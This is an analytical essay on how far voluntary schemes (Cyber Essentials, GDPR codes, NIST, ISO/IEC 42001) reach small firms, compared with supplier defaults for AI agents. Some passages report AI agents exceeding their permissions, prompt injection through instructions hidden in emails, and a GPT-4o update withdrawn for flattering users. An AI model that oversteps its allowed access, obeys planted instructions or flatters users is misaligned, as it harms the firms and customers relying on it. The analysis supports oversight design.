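In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an October 2024 speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. She presented this as proof that the scheme works. Anne W, writing for the NCSC in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, explains that the figure comes from the provider of the free cyber insurance included with the certificate.

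The comparison is between firms that chose to certify and firms that did not, and the two groups probably differed beforehand. A firm that pays for a security certificate is more likely to have an IT contractor, a customer who cares about security or an owner who worries about it. Any of these would reduce its claims even without the certificate.

A made-up example shows how far this could go. Suppose firms with all five controls make 1 claim per 1,000 firms a year and other firms make 30. Suppose also that the certificate changes nothing, that 97% of certified firms already had the controls, and that 24% of uncertified firms have them, as in DSIT's survey of all businesses. Claims per 1,000 firms would then be

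certified: 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.9

uncertified: 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 30 = 23.0

The insurer's finding that certified firms make 92% fewer claims doesn't show how much of the difference certification caused. Firms that already had the controls may have been more likely to certify. That alone could produce the 92% difference if firms without the controls made thirty times as many claims as firms with them. The real gap is probably smaller, so some of the difference may well be an effect of certification.

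The insurance may distort the comparison further. Eligible firms with a turnover under £20 million get £25,000 of cover at no extra charge, and some may forget they have it. A firm that buys cyber insurance separately may do so because it expects trouble.

A fairer test would look at firms that had no choice, which largely avoids the problem of keen firms selecting themselves. St James's Place, a British pensions and life insurance company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses, most of them presumably small, to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. Its head of cyber security reports about 80% fewer security incidents. But the figure is self-reported and appears in the NCSC's promotional brochure, and there was no comparison group, so other security work at the time could account for part of the drop.

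### The GDPR's codes of conduct and certificates

The GDPR also has voluntary tools, and it requires authorities to consider smaller firms' needs when promoting them. In a code of conduct, a trade association or similar body explains what the law means for its members. A data protection authority approves the code, and an accredited monitoring body checks that the firms that sign up follow it. A code for online shops could specify, for instance, how long to keep help-desk messages, which would have left the owner of the camping shop with less to guess.

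Under the law's *Article 42 Certification*, an accredited body checks particular uses of personal data against approved criteria and issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years and can be withdrawn. Certification doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility, but an authority must take it into account when deciding on a fine.

Very few codes exist. By mid-2024, six years after the law took effect, authorities had approved two EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, and six national ones, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The register in the EDPB's *Codes of conduct* has since grown to 39 entries, but some of these are rules for accrediting monitoring bodies, not codes. The Austrian code for bookkeepers and payroll clerks, listed in the register's Croatian edition, the EDPB's *Kodeksi ponašanja*, could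 suit small firms. A trade association owns it and two outside bodies monitor it.

The EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks* listed 17 entries in August 2026. Several do not apply to a shop. EuroPriSe certifies only companies that process data on behalf of others, AUDITOR is for cloud providers, and one version of Europrivacy is for data importers outside Europe. A shop can apply to a general scheme, such as the main version of Europrivacy.

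Nobody seems to have counted the small firms that use certification or codes of conduct. Businesses told the Commission that certification is "not widely used" because developing the schemes is slow and complex. For codes, they blamed the burden of setting up a monitoring body, authorities that didn't engage, and long approval times. As a result, most small firms had no code for their trade to join. In 2025 the Commission proposed opening both tools to somewhat larger companies, as the EDPB noted, but that does not address the shortage.

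One of the GDPR's voluntary tools has caught on with small firms. In 2021 the Commission published standard clauses for contracts between a firm and a supplier that handles its data. Some companies, mainly small and medium-sized ones, use them in whole or in part, while larger companies tend to prefer their own wording. The clauses are free and ready to use, and they meet a duty the firm already has.

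### The NIST frameworks and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST published a voluntary framework for cyber security in 2014, nine years before its AI framework. Both group a long list of outcomes under broad functions, such as "protect" and "recover" in the cyber security framework. The evaluation of Cyber Essentials, which the UK government sponsored, is one of the few surveys that break down use of the NIST cyber security framework by firm size, though the figures are British and date from late 2023.

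| Staff | Never held Cyber Essentials | Current or former holders |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 4% | 6% |
| 10–49 | 5% | 5% |
| 50–249 | 6% | 8% |
| 250 or more | 14% | 22% |

A larger share of micro-firms say they use NIST's framework than hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, but anyone can claim to use a free framework, and a few respondents seem to have misunderstood the question. When asked which other cyber security schemes they used, some named ISO 9001, a quality management standard, and one named "Carbon Neutral". Among micro-firms without Cyber Essentials, 80% said they used no scheme.

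There are no comparable figures for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001. NIST neither certifies firms nor registers users, and ISO's annual survey counts certificates by country and industry, not by company size. Commercial surveys of AI governance tend to question managers at large companies. The best-known ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holders are companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which supply AI to others.

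A rough ceiling for the United Kingdom is possible, though. DSIT found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, and that 24% of those had some cyber security practice or process for managing its risks. That makes

0.31 × 0.24 ≈ 7%

of all businesses. The 7% includes any measure at all, even a rule against pasting passwords into a chatbot, and businesses of every size. Firms that follow a published AI framework should be a small part of it, and small firms that do so a smaller part still. Another 38% of the same group said they planned to introduce such practices within a year. The slide in small firms' cyber security policies is a reason not to count on that.

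The Cyber Essentials evaluation suggests that firms can hold a management-system certificate and still lack basic security controls. Pye Tait found 53 organisations that were certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but had never held Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of its five controls. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure, so the same gap is likely among firms certified to it.

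### The case for voluntary schemes

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that a scheme can keep up with a technology when a law can't. The NCSC reviews the Cyber Essentials controls every year, and Singapore revised its framework for agents four months after launching it, while the EU was still postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties. Supporters also argue that a scheme gives buyers and sellers a shared vocabulary. "Are you Cyber Essentials certified?" is quicker to ask and answer than a long questionnaire. Buyers can then write those terms into contracts, which gives the scheme force without a new law or regulator. Supporters don't usually claim that every firm will join.

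Cyber Essentials is a good test of this argument because, soon after launching it, the British government began to require a certificate for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT services. The number of certificates issued each month grew from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024. When Pye Tait asked holders for their main reason for first getting certified, 35% named a contract and 17% a customer's requirement. Among micro-firms, only 9% said they had wanted to improve their security.

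Application records support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In the year to June 2026, about 29% of certificates followed another party's requirement, and government contracts accounted for 11%. The largest group, 40%, went to firms that wanted to give customers confidence. That group grew by 79% in two years, while certificates for government contracts grew by 22%. So the requirement seems to have got the scheme started, and much of the later growth came from firms that nobody had formally required to certify, which is roughly what the supporters would predict.

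Requirements for Cyber Essentials are still spreading. The Ministry of Defence has asked all its industry partners to obtain a certification that includes it by 31 December 2026 (*One year of Defence Cyber Certification*, 2026). DSIT found that 26% of large businesses now require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, up from 10% a year earlier, although the sample of large businesses was small. Among all businesses, the figure is 3%.

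Shared vocabulary has helped less than it might have. About three quarters of certified organisations told Pye Tait that the certificate made it easier to prove their security to customers. Others still had to complete customers' security questionnaires in full, and one large company complained that no customer had ever let it skip questions because of the certificate. Several holders also said that recertifying gets harder with each annual update, and a firm of twelve has nobody whose job is to follow the changes.

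Some supporters of Cyber Essentials think the voluntary approach has failed. A micro-firm owner told Pye Tait that the government's approach of "asking nicely is not working" and that organisations respond only when they have to. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, said in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* that uptake was so low that it was hard to tell whether the scheme was value for money. He worried that the government had offered plenty of incentives and no penalties, but doubted that making the scheme compulsory for everyone would justify the cost of enforcing it.

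Firms that get certified to win contracts may do only the minimum. A few of the organisations Pye Tait interviewed said Cyber Essentials had not made them take security more seriously, partly because it was a "tick-box" exercise for getting contracts. About 70% of the certificates held by firms with fewer than 50 staff are at the basic level, where nobody tests the computers.

### What went with uptake

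| Scheme | What a firm has to do | Price for a small firm | Who asks for it | Uptake among small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Put five controls in place | From £330 plus VAT a year | Government, some large companies | 1.4% under 10 staff, 7.4% with 10–49 |
| GDPR codes of conduct | Follow a code, if its trade has one | Varies | Hardly anyone | No count |
| GDPR certification | Meet a catalogue of criteria and pass an audit | Varies | Hardly anyone | No count |
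| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Choose from a long list of outcomes | Free | Mainly American public bodies and large companies | 4–5% say they use it (UK, 2023) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Choose from 72 outcomes | Free | Few buyers | No count |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a management system and consider 38 controls | Roughly €10,000–15,000 over three years | Some buyers of software | No count |

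Cyber Essentials is the only one of these schemes with solid evidence of uptake among small firms. It combines a short list of concrete controls, a low price and buyers who ask for certification. With so few schemes to compare, it is impossible to say how much each contributed. A low price isn't enough on its own, because the NIST frameworks are free. A short list isn't enough either, because most firms with fewer than 50 staff that have heard of Cyber Essentials don't get certified.

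Buyers probably have the most influence on whether small firms get certified. About 85% of micro-firms gave a commercial reason for getting their first certificate, such as a contract or a wish to stand out from competitors. The camping shop has less reason to get one because its buyers don't ask for it.

However, small firms said in interviews that they relied on their IT company for guidance, and one chief executive said the provider "has the final say". In DSIT's survey, 44% of micro-firms had an outside cyber security provider. Some of these providers already push their customers towards Cyber Essentials. They could also promote a short list of settings for AI agents, but someone would need to write it first.

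## How far the GDPR evidence applies to AI agents

Suppose a public body did write a short list of settings for AI agents and gave it to small firms for free. The GDPR evidence is a reason to expect little from it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The GDPR changed what small firms do, but unevenly.
2. It had strong support: it was binding, it threatened fines, and the authorities and the press gave it wide publicity.
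3. That support caused part of the change.
4. A voluntary framework for agents has no such support.
5. So it should reach fewer small firms than the GDPR did.

The conclusion also assumes that nothing about agents makes up for the missing support. Even if every assumption holds, the argument supports only the claim of "fewer", without an estimate of how many.

### Whether the premises hold

Li and colleagues warn that the figures used in official assessments of the GDPR usually cover only part of the law or record people's perceptions. For example, the European Commission declared the law an overall success after two years, citing a survey of public awareness and counts of what the authorities had done. Negative assessments have the same weakness. The German surveys record how managers feel about the law, and the STAR II researchers met only eleven firms face to face. This evidence would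 miss a beauty salon that stopped asking customers for their date of birth, so the GDPR may have changed more than researchers have seen. If so, a voluntary framework could also reach more firms than the pessimistic reading implies, though still fewer than the law.

Few firms are ever fined under the GDPR, but the threat of fines seems to have prompted some changes, such as fairer cookie pop-ups. It also drew attention mainly to visible documents like the privacy notice. Under a framework without fines, firms may therefore skip paperwork more than practical safeguards. An owner who fears no penalty has little reason to write an AI policy, but may still want to cap the refunds an agent can issue.

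A framework for agents has some support in existing law. The GDPR applies to the camping shop's agent because the agent handles customers' addresses, and the Air Canada case shows that a firm can be liable for what its chatbot promises, but no authority will ask the shop about its refund cap.

AI agents have had much more publicity than the frameworks. Bluehost, a web-hosting company that sells AI tools to small firms, reports that 79% of small-business owners are aware of AI agents and 16% have deployed one. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* surveyed 351 people online between February and May 2025, nearly all from organisations operating in the United States. Only 14% of the small companies reported familiarity with most major standards. The share is probably lower among shops, because the survey recruited partly through AI newsletters and counted companies with up to 500 staff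 as small.

Publicity about harm doesn't reliably change practice either. In interviews for DSIT's latest survey, people said the much-reported cyber attacks of 2025 had moved security up their organisation's agenda. But the share of businesses that trained staff in security stayed at 19%.

### Losses that fall on the firm itself

When the camping shop keeps old messages for too long, the risk falls mostly on its customers. When its agent refunds the wrong people, the shop pays, and this is the best reason to think the GDPR comparison too pessimistic. Suppose the shop issues 2,500 refunds a year, averaging €80, and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. The yearly loss is

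2,500 × 0.01 × €80 = €2,000

which is far more than the few euros a year that the shop can expect to lose in GDPR fines. If an employee approved every refund by hand, at a minute each, it would cost about €1,470 a year. That pays for itself once the agent gets more than about 0.7% of refunds wrong, provided the employee catches every mistake. The 1% is invented, however, and the owner won't know the real rate until somebody counts.

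Firms seem to react to their own losses. Of the businesses that had noticed a breach or attack, 61% told DSIT they had acted to prevent another, compared with 38% that had made changes after coming across government guidance on cyber security. The two groups differ in other ways, and the most common response to a breach was training or some other change involving people, which often means reminding staff to be careful. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that organisations were more likely to have improved the five Cyber Essentials controls if they had suffered an incident with a tangible impact.

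Many companies were cautious about AI agents before suffering any loss from them. Lichtenberg (2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes alone. The survey's sponsors, Workato and Amazon Web Services, both sell to companies that automate their work. An owner who distrusts agents may restrict them without having read any framework.

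Self-interest is limited here because an agent can also harm people outside the firm, for example by sending one customer's order history to another. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 65% reported an incident involving an agent in the past year (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Of these incidents, 61% led to data exposure and 35% to financial loss. Token Security, which sells security for agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions, so the 65% figure may be too high. But the most frequent harm, data exposure, was the kind that small firms handled poorly under the GDPR.

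The other limitation is that a cap the owner sets after losing €2,000 doesn't count towards a framework's reach unless the framework contributed something, such as another limit worth setting.

### Shorter lists and cheaper paperwork

A voluntary list can be much shorter than the GDPR, which would help with some of the obstacles small firms face. Among the smaller companies in Gradient Flow's survey, 54% named pressure to launch quickly as a barrier to governing AI, and 40% named lack of budget. A list that takes an afternoon to follow is easier to fit in before a busy period.

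A short list can still be little known, though. One small-business owner told DSIT's interviewers that the government should offer "a really simple" guide to cyber security. The NCSC already publishes one, the Small Business Guide, which 13% of micro-firms and 17% of firms with 10 to 49 staff had heard of.

Firms' responses to government cyber guidance are more encouraging. Of the businesses that recalled any, 23% made a technical change, 17% changed staffing or training, and 11% changed their governance. This is roughly the reverse of the GDPR pattern, in which small firms rewrote their notices more often than they changed how they stored data. British cyber guidance is mostly short and names specific controls, which may explain the difference. However, 46% of the businesses that recalled guidance did nothing, and the most common single change, at 10%, was to hire an outside provider. The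 answers are also self-reported and cover businesses of every size.

Koch and Wellbrock suggest a one-page "agent charter", which is short enough that a small firm might finish it. It states the agent's purpose, users and data sources, what it may and may not do, who is responsible, how to judge its success and how to shut it down. An owner could write one for the help-desk agent quickly, though somebody would still have to set the limits in the software. A shorter list can also mean more work. According to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, the six practices that replaced Australia's ten guardrails are more prescriptive and put more weight on reviewing systems after launch.

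AI tools can do much of the remaining paperwork. The camping shop would need 41 hours to set up Singapore's framework, including about 15 for reading the framework and the supplier's contract, sorting the agent's actions by risk, and writing down how to stop the agent. A chatbot could perhaps halve those 15 hours. It would save little of the 90 hours of yearly upkeep, because 68 of them are for approving refunds and reading logs.

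Another AI system could read the logs, and might do it better than the bookkeeper, since it could check every refund instead of a weekly sample. A system with an administrator's login could even find and set the refund cap. The shop would then have a second agent with wider access than the one it was meant to restrain.

### Speed and updates

The GDPR comparison can also be too optimistic. A shop that keeps old messages too long can fix this next month with little harm done, but an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone checks its work.

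Suppose a customer finds wording that gets a refund without returning the goods, and posts it on a forum on Friday evening. If 200 people use it over the weekend to claim €80 each, the shop has lost €16,000 by Monday. Capping each refund at €50 would still have allowed a loss of €10,000, because people would have claimed for cheaper goods. Reading the logs once a week would not have reduced the loss, but a €500 limit on each day's total refunds would have held it to €1,500 from Friday to Sunday.

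Few organisations appear to stop an agent automatically. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran their agents fully autonomously. When an agent went beyond its scope, 38% required a person's approval, 24% required a log entry and only 11% blocked the action. A log entry does not help a shop when nobody is there to read it. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, 53% of respondents said agents had exceeded their intended permissions. The first survey's respondents were IT and security professionals, and a shop without such staff would probably do worse on its own.

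Suppliers also change agents after firms have assessed them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A refund agent running on such a model might give in to more customers even though the shop had changed nothing. Small firms are badly placed to notice such changes. In a DSIT survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies, and another 12% did not consider it at all.

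Each such change can also put the firm's documents about the agent out of date. Among businesses with a cyber security policy, 77% had reviewed it within the past year. But if a firm reviews its documents about the agent once a year and the supplier changes the agent every month, the documents are on average six changes behind.

Firms interested in responsible AI have the same trouble. Nearly 250 Australian organisations completed Fifth Quadrant's online self-assessment. Leadership was engaged at 53% of them, and 45% had a risk or governance committee. Only 20% had robust processes to detect unintended consequences and changes in a system's performance after launch, and 17% had oversight suited to autonomous or self-learning systems. Fifth Quadrant also surveyed 418 people responsible for AI in their organisations for the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*. Of these, 58% claimed confidence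 in human oversight, but only 23% had fully implemented it.

### AI that nobody approved

A framework can cover only the agents that the owner knows about. Bitkom's *Beschäftigte nutzen vermehrt Schatten-KI* (2025) reports a telephone survey of 604 German companies with at least 20 staff. Of these, 8% said employees widely used private AI tools at work, 17% knew of isolated cases, and another 17% suspected that it happened. The share that felt certain it didn't happen fell from 37% to 29% in a year, while the share with rules on AI use rose from 15% to 23%.

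Employees report far more unapproved use than companies do:

| Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|
| 604 German companies, mid-2025 | 25% know that staff use private AI tools, 17% suspect it |
| Over 1,000 US employees, 2025 | 59% use unapproved AI tools |
| 2,400 US workers, spring 2026 | 55% of full-time employees use unapproved AI tools |
| Over 1,700 data security professionals | 29% of employees have used unapproved AI agents |

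The 59% comes from the security website Cybernews, as reported in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, and the 55% from *Your employees’ hidden AI habits that put your business at risk*, by the freelance marketplace Upwork. The rows measure different things. A company counts as one answer whether one employee or fifty use such tools, and American habits may differ from German ones. Most of the tools are probably chatbots, which can leak a customer's details but can't overwrite stock records.

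The 29% figure for agents is the most relevant and the least reliable. Microsoft presents it as a share of employees, but according to SecurityBrief UK, it comes from a Microsoft-commissioned survey of data security professionals. They are not typical employees, and if they were describing their colleagues, they were guessing about something people hide from them.

Searches of companies' systems give firmer evidence. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% of organisations had discovered an agent they didn't know about in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. About 40% said they commonly found such agents in bought software with built-in automation, which is how the camping shop got its agent.

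"Unapproved" means less in a firm of twelve people, which has no approval procedure. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools, and in a small firm the senior manager is the owner. An owner who connects an agent has, in a sense, approved it without telling anybody or writing it down. Small size also makes it easier to find out which tools are in use, since people who work close together tend to hear what the others are using.

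Firms had a similar problem under the GDPR when employees kept customer lists in private spreadsheets. Unlike a spreadsheet, though, an agent can keep sending emails for months after the employee who set it up leaves. Only 21% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

### An estimate of reach

For a framework that has to work through the small firm itself, reach is roughly

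reach = H × A × C

where H is the share of small deployers that hear of the framework, A the share of those that act on it, and C the share of those whose action changes how the agent runs. The formula leaves out firms whose supplier follows the framework for them.

No one has measured these shares for agents, so the values below come from the nearest cases, mostly Cyber Essentials and the GDPR.

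| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: hear of it | 14%: micro-firms that have heard of Cyber Essentials | 25%: the same for firms with 10–49 staff | 58%: businesses that recall any government cyber guidance |
| A: act on it | 10%: certificates as a share of micro-firms that know the scheme | 30%: the same for firms with 10–49 staff | 50%: STAR II's interviewed firms that prepared for the GDPR |
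| C: change the agent | 12%: British cookie pop-ups that met three minimum legal conditions | 32%: Australian organisations with oversight suited to autonomous systems, relative to those with engaged leadership | 61%: technical changes as a share of all firms that changed anything after seeing cyber guidance |

The products are

low: 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.12 ≈ 0.002

middle: 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.024

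high: 0.58 × 0.50 × 0.61 ≈ 0.18

A voluntary framework would therefore change how about 24 of every 1,000 small firms with an agent run it, with a range from 2 to about 180. Both ends are unlikely, because each needs all three shares to be extreme at once. DSIT's figures offer a check on the high end. If 58% of businesses recalled some government cyber guidance and 23% of those made a technical change, about 13% of all businesses did so. That figure covers several campaigns and schemes, some a decade old, and includes larger firms. Matching that rate among shops would be a very good result for a new agent framework.

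The same formula gives a rough figure for the GDPR. Assume that every small firm had heard of the law, that half acted, as in the STAR II interviews, and that half of those changed how they handled data, which is close to what small Danish companies reported. Then

1.00 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

so the law reached about a quarter of small firms, some ten times the middle estimate for a voluntary framework. Hearing of it matters most to this gap. H is four times as high for the GDPR, while A and C are each about one and a half times as high. Legal force seems to have helped mainly by making sure that owners knew there was something to do.

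An advertising campaign may not close most of the gap. The firms that hear of a framework first are probably the ones most inclined to follow it, so A should fall as H rises. DSIT's figures fit this: the share of businesses that recalled government guidance rose from 38% to 58% in a year, and among them the share that had done nothing about it rose from 39% to 46%. Part of the increase in awareness must come from a change in the survey, which had added two schemes to the list it read out.

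C is a guess, even in the middle column, because a firm can have engaged leadership without acting on a framework, and can oversee an AI system without setting a refund cap. Gradient Flow's figures for smaller companies don't settle it either. About 55% had an AI policy, but the survey's write-up gives both 9% and 29% as the share that monitor their AI systems in use. Dividing each by 55% gives 16% and 53%.

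The middle estimate should also be somewhat lower, because it includes firms that would have set the same limits without a framework. If these are a third of the firms counted, reach falls from 2.4% to 1.6%.

Researchers could replace the guess for C with a measurement. They could recruit a few hundred small shops with refund agents, give half of them a framework, and some months later have test customers ask every agent for a refund slightly above the recommended cap. Comparing how many agents paid in each group would show what the framework had changed.

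## Controls set by model developers and platforms

The estimate that a voluntary framework would change how about 24 in 1,000 small firms run their agents counts only firms that apply the framework themselves. If the help-desk software comes with a refund cap already switched on, the owner of the camping shop doesn't have to hear of a framework, understand it or find time to apply it.

### Who can decide what

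A model's developer influences how the model behaves in every product built on it, mostly through training. For instance, developers train models to treat instructions hidden in a customer's email as text to read, not as orders to follow. Training makes models less likely to follow hidden instructions but can't rule it out. Anthropic warns companies that use Cowork, its agent for office work, that the risk from such instructions is "non-zero".

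Developers also write usage rules, which bind their customers by contract. Under the usage policy that Anthropic introduced in September 2025, a chatbot that talks to consumers must disclose that it is AI, and a qualified person must review its output in areas such as law, health and finance. OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review. These human review rules probably do not cover an €80 refund. A firm like the camping shop usually has no contract with the developer, because the platform buys access to the model and passes the rules on in its own terms. The developer also cannot see whether the warehouse has scanned the tent back in.

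The platform has more control than the model developer over what an agent can do, because it builds the connection between the model and the firm's systems. It can leave out a tool, cap payments, hold a payment until a person approves it, log the agent's actions and provide an off switch. A cap in the payment system applies whatever text the model produces.

Limits on what an agent can do can differ between products that use the same developer's models. In the Chrome browser, Anthropic blocks Claude from making purchases or other financial transactions in every approval mode, according to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In Claude for Small Business, a package of ready-made tasks, Claude can handle refunds through PayPal once the owner approves, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Small Business*.

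When a firm hires an integrator, the integrator chooses the settings that the platform leaves open, such as which records the agent may change and when it must pass a case to a person. Koch and Wellbrock advise against starting with hiring decisions, legal commitments or large payments that nobody approves. They also point out that a firm can buy a model or license a platform but can't outsource its knowledge of how its own invoices and customer exceptions work. An integrator who never talks to the bookkeeper will configure the agent without that knowledge. Koch and Wellbrock have no field data on how often integrators choose settings that suit the firm.

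An integrator can also insist on a safeguard. Microsoft advises resellers of its cloud services to consider contract terms that deny customers administrator roles unless their accounts use multi-factor authentication, which many cyber insurers also expect. An integrator could similarly refuse to connect an agent to a shop's payment system until the owner chose a daily limit.

### What the products do by default

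Gorgias sells help-desk software to online shops, and its AI agent works with shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify. According to Gorgias' *AI Agent explained*, the agent starts answering customers once the owner has connected the shop and turned the agent on for a channel such as email. It can look up a parcel, check whether an item is in stock and explain the returns policy. It passes a conversation to staff if it can't answer confidently, the topic is sensitive or the customer seems frustrated.

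Gorgias' agent can't change an order until somebody gives it an "action". Connecting Shopify adds ready-made actions, such as cancelling an order, to the shop's library, but Gorgias' *Create an action for AI Agent* explains that they run only after staff add them to the agent's instructions. The camping shop's agent could issue refunds even though the owner had never chosen a setting, so it could not have come from Gorgias in that state.

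Actions that the shop builds itself have looser defaults. They can run as soon as the owner saves them, and the agent decides when to use them based on their names and descriptions. Conditions, such as a maximum order total, are optional. Before an irreversible action, the agent by default asks the shopper, not the shop, to confirm. This catches misunderstandings but doesn't stop a shopper who is trying to get a refund they aren't owed.

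Anthropic's *Small Business* lists 43 ready-made workflows in Claude for Small Business, up from 15 at launch, for jobs such as planning payroll and chasing invoices. Each starts in an approval mode in which nothing "sends, posts, or pays" until the owner agrees. Once owners trust a workflow, they can let it run on a schedule.

These workflows run inside Cowork, which has looser defaults for small customers than for large ones. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, new Cowork tasks start in "Automatically approve" mode, where Claude checks each action for safety, blocks any it judges unsafe and asks a person only when needed. On Enterprise plans, new tasks start in manual mode. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page described the automatic default as still rolling out to Team plans, so the default has recently moved towards less human approval.

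Two safeguards remain on a Team plan. Before a connected tool can change records, an employee has to approve the tool for that task, unless the organisation's owner allows permanent approval. Anthropic also requires explicit permission before Cowork permanently deletes a file. If the marketing employee asked Cowork to tidy the stock records, it would stop for approval, though a single approval might cover 300 records.

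QuickBooks Online, Intuit's accounting software, gives owners less choice. Intuit describes AI features that sort bank transactions, follow up on invoices and run payroll, involving the payroll manager only for confirmations or approvals. It says customers currently can't turn the features off individually. On Intuit's forum, a customer asked how to turn off all AI agents for processing transactions because the software was posting payments to the wrong customers when two owed the same amount. An employee replied that no such option was available.

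Another reply from the company, to kat97 in *How do I turn off AI on my QuickBooks Online account?*, contradicts this. It says customers can turn off the payroll agent and switch the accounting agent back to the older banking page. The two answers may describe different versions of the product. Some functions also have their own switches, such as the automatic late fees covered in Intuit's *Get started with the Payments Agent*. An owner would have to piece together what is running from help pages and forum posts.

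Sidekick, Shopify's assistant for shop owners, has the strictest default. According to Shopify's *Getting started with Sidekick*, it never changes a shop without the owner's approval, and it can't talk to customers. Approval is easy to get because the owner is already at the screen. An agent that answers customers overnight would have to leave them waiting until the owner could approve its replies.

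| Product | Works without further set-up | Who approves changes by default | What the customer must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorgias AI Agent | Answers and order look-ups, once live | The shopper, for irreversible actions | Which actions to add, and any conditions on them |
| Claude for Small Business, in Cowork on a Team plan | Ready-made workflows; automatic approval of most steps in new Cowork tasks | The user, before anything goes out or a connected tool changes records | Whether to return to manual approval, and which workflows may run on a schedule |
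| QuickBooks Online | AI features for bookkeeping, invoices and payroll | The payroll manager, for payroll; less clear elsewhere | Which functions to opt out of, where Intuit allows it |
| Shopify Sidekick | Advice and proposed changes | The owner, every time | Nothing |

These are the suppliers' own descriptions. Documentation of a default doesn't show how many shops keep it or how the agent behaves with real customers.

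### What happened when suppliers turned on two-step login

The best evidence that defaults reach firms that read no guidance comes from two-step login. Microsoft began offering it and related protections to its business customers in 2014. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020), writing for the company's identity security team, conceded that marketing had largely failed to get customers to use them. By the most optimistic measure, about 9% of users in organisations had ever logged in with a second step. Weinert argued that small businesses want to get email working as quickly as possible and don't configure security settings until they are hacked.

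In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on two-step login by default for new organisations, whatever they paid, while letting them turn it off. By January 2020 it had done this for more than 60,000 organisations. A few hundred, roughly 1%, had opted out, mostly to use more advanced controls. About 5,000 other organisations had chosen the new settings themselves.

*Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that Microsoft's security default covered more than 30 million organisations by May 2022, and that Microsoft was extending it to older customers who had never changed their security settings. Administrators could postpone it for 14 days or refuse it. Many of these companies had no IT staff. Microsoft reports that it enabled the default for 20 million customers on free accounts and that 94% keep it. Dark Reading's *Microsoft: Multifactor Adoption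 Remains Low* reports that in early 2022, 78% of organisations using Microsoft's login service did not use two-step login for their user accounts.

Weinert also reports that organisations on the default suffered 80% fewer compromises than all organisations taken together. Because that comparison group includes the protected organisations themselves, the gap between protected and unprotected ones must be larger. Let q be the share of organisations on the default, and set the average compromise rate at 1. Protected organisations then have a rate of 0.2, and the rest have

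u = (1 − 0.2q) / (1 − q)

If half of all organisations were on the default, u would be 1.8 and the protected organisations would have 89% fewer compromises than the others.

However, Microsoft did not assign the default at random. The protected organisations were mostly new, so they had fewer old accounts whose passwords criminals already knew. That alone would lower their compromise rate, and the published figures don't separate this effect from that of the default.

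There is more direct evidence that two-step login works. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and Romero (2023) studied business accounts with suspicious activity on Microsoft's login service and reviewed accounts by hand to estimate how many had been broken into. Two-step login cut the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% where the password had already leaked. All three researchers worked for Microsoft, and people who use two-step login may be more careful in other ways too, but that care alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

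Google similarly enrolled more than 150 million private users in two-step login automatically. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reports a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among them, which suggests a comparison of the same people before and after enrollment. SC Media instead says enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as accounts Google had not enrolled. If that was the comparison, some of the difference could come from which accounts Google chose to enroll first.

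For small firms, the important comparison is between the 9% of users who used two-step login when Microsoft only recommended it and the 94% of organisations that kept it when Microsoft turned it on. The gap is too wide to result only from comparing users with organisations.

A similar default for agents could easily reach more firms than a framework does. If M is the share of small firms with agents that use a particular supplier, and K is the share of those that keep its default, then

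reach = M × K

A supplier with 10% of the market and a K of 94% would reach 9.4% of small firms that use agents, about four times the middle estimate of 2.4% for a voluntary framework. Strictly, the 9.4% counts as a framework's reach only if a framework prompted the supplier to act.

K would probably be lower for a refund cap than for two-step login, which takes a few seconds and suits nearly every firm. A low cap sends more refunds to staff, and an owner may raise it in the first busy week. But even if only half the customers kept the cap, this one supplier would reach 5% of small firms with agents, twice the middle estimate.

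### What the defaults would do for the camping shop

Suppose the camping shop runs on Shopify and uses Gorgias, and the owner has added the ready-made actions for cancelling an order and sending a free replacement.

| What could go wrong | What the defaults do | What the shop has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overwrites stock records | Prevent it until staff add an action that changes them | Which changes the agent needs to make |
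| A customer wants a refund for a tent that has already left | The cancel action refuses, because it works only on unshipped orders | When a returned tent counts as received |
| A customer falsely reports a broken tent | Little: the agent can send a second tent free | Whether to ask for a photo, and up to what price |
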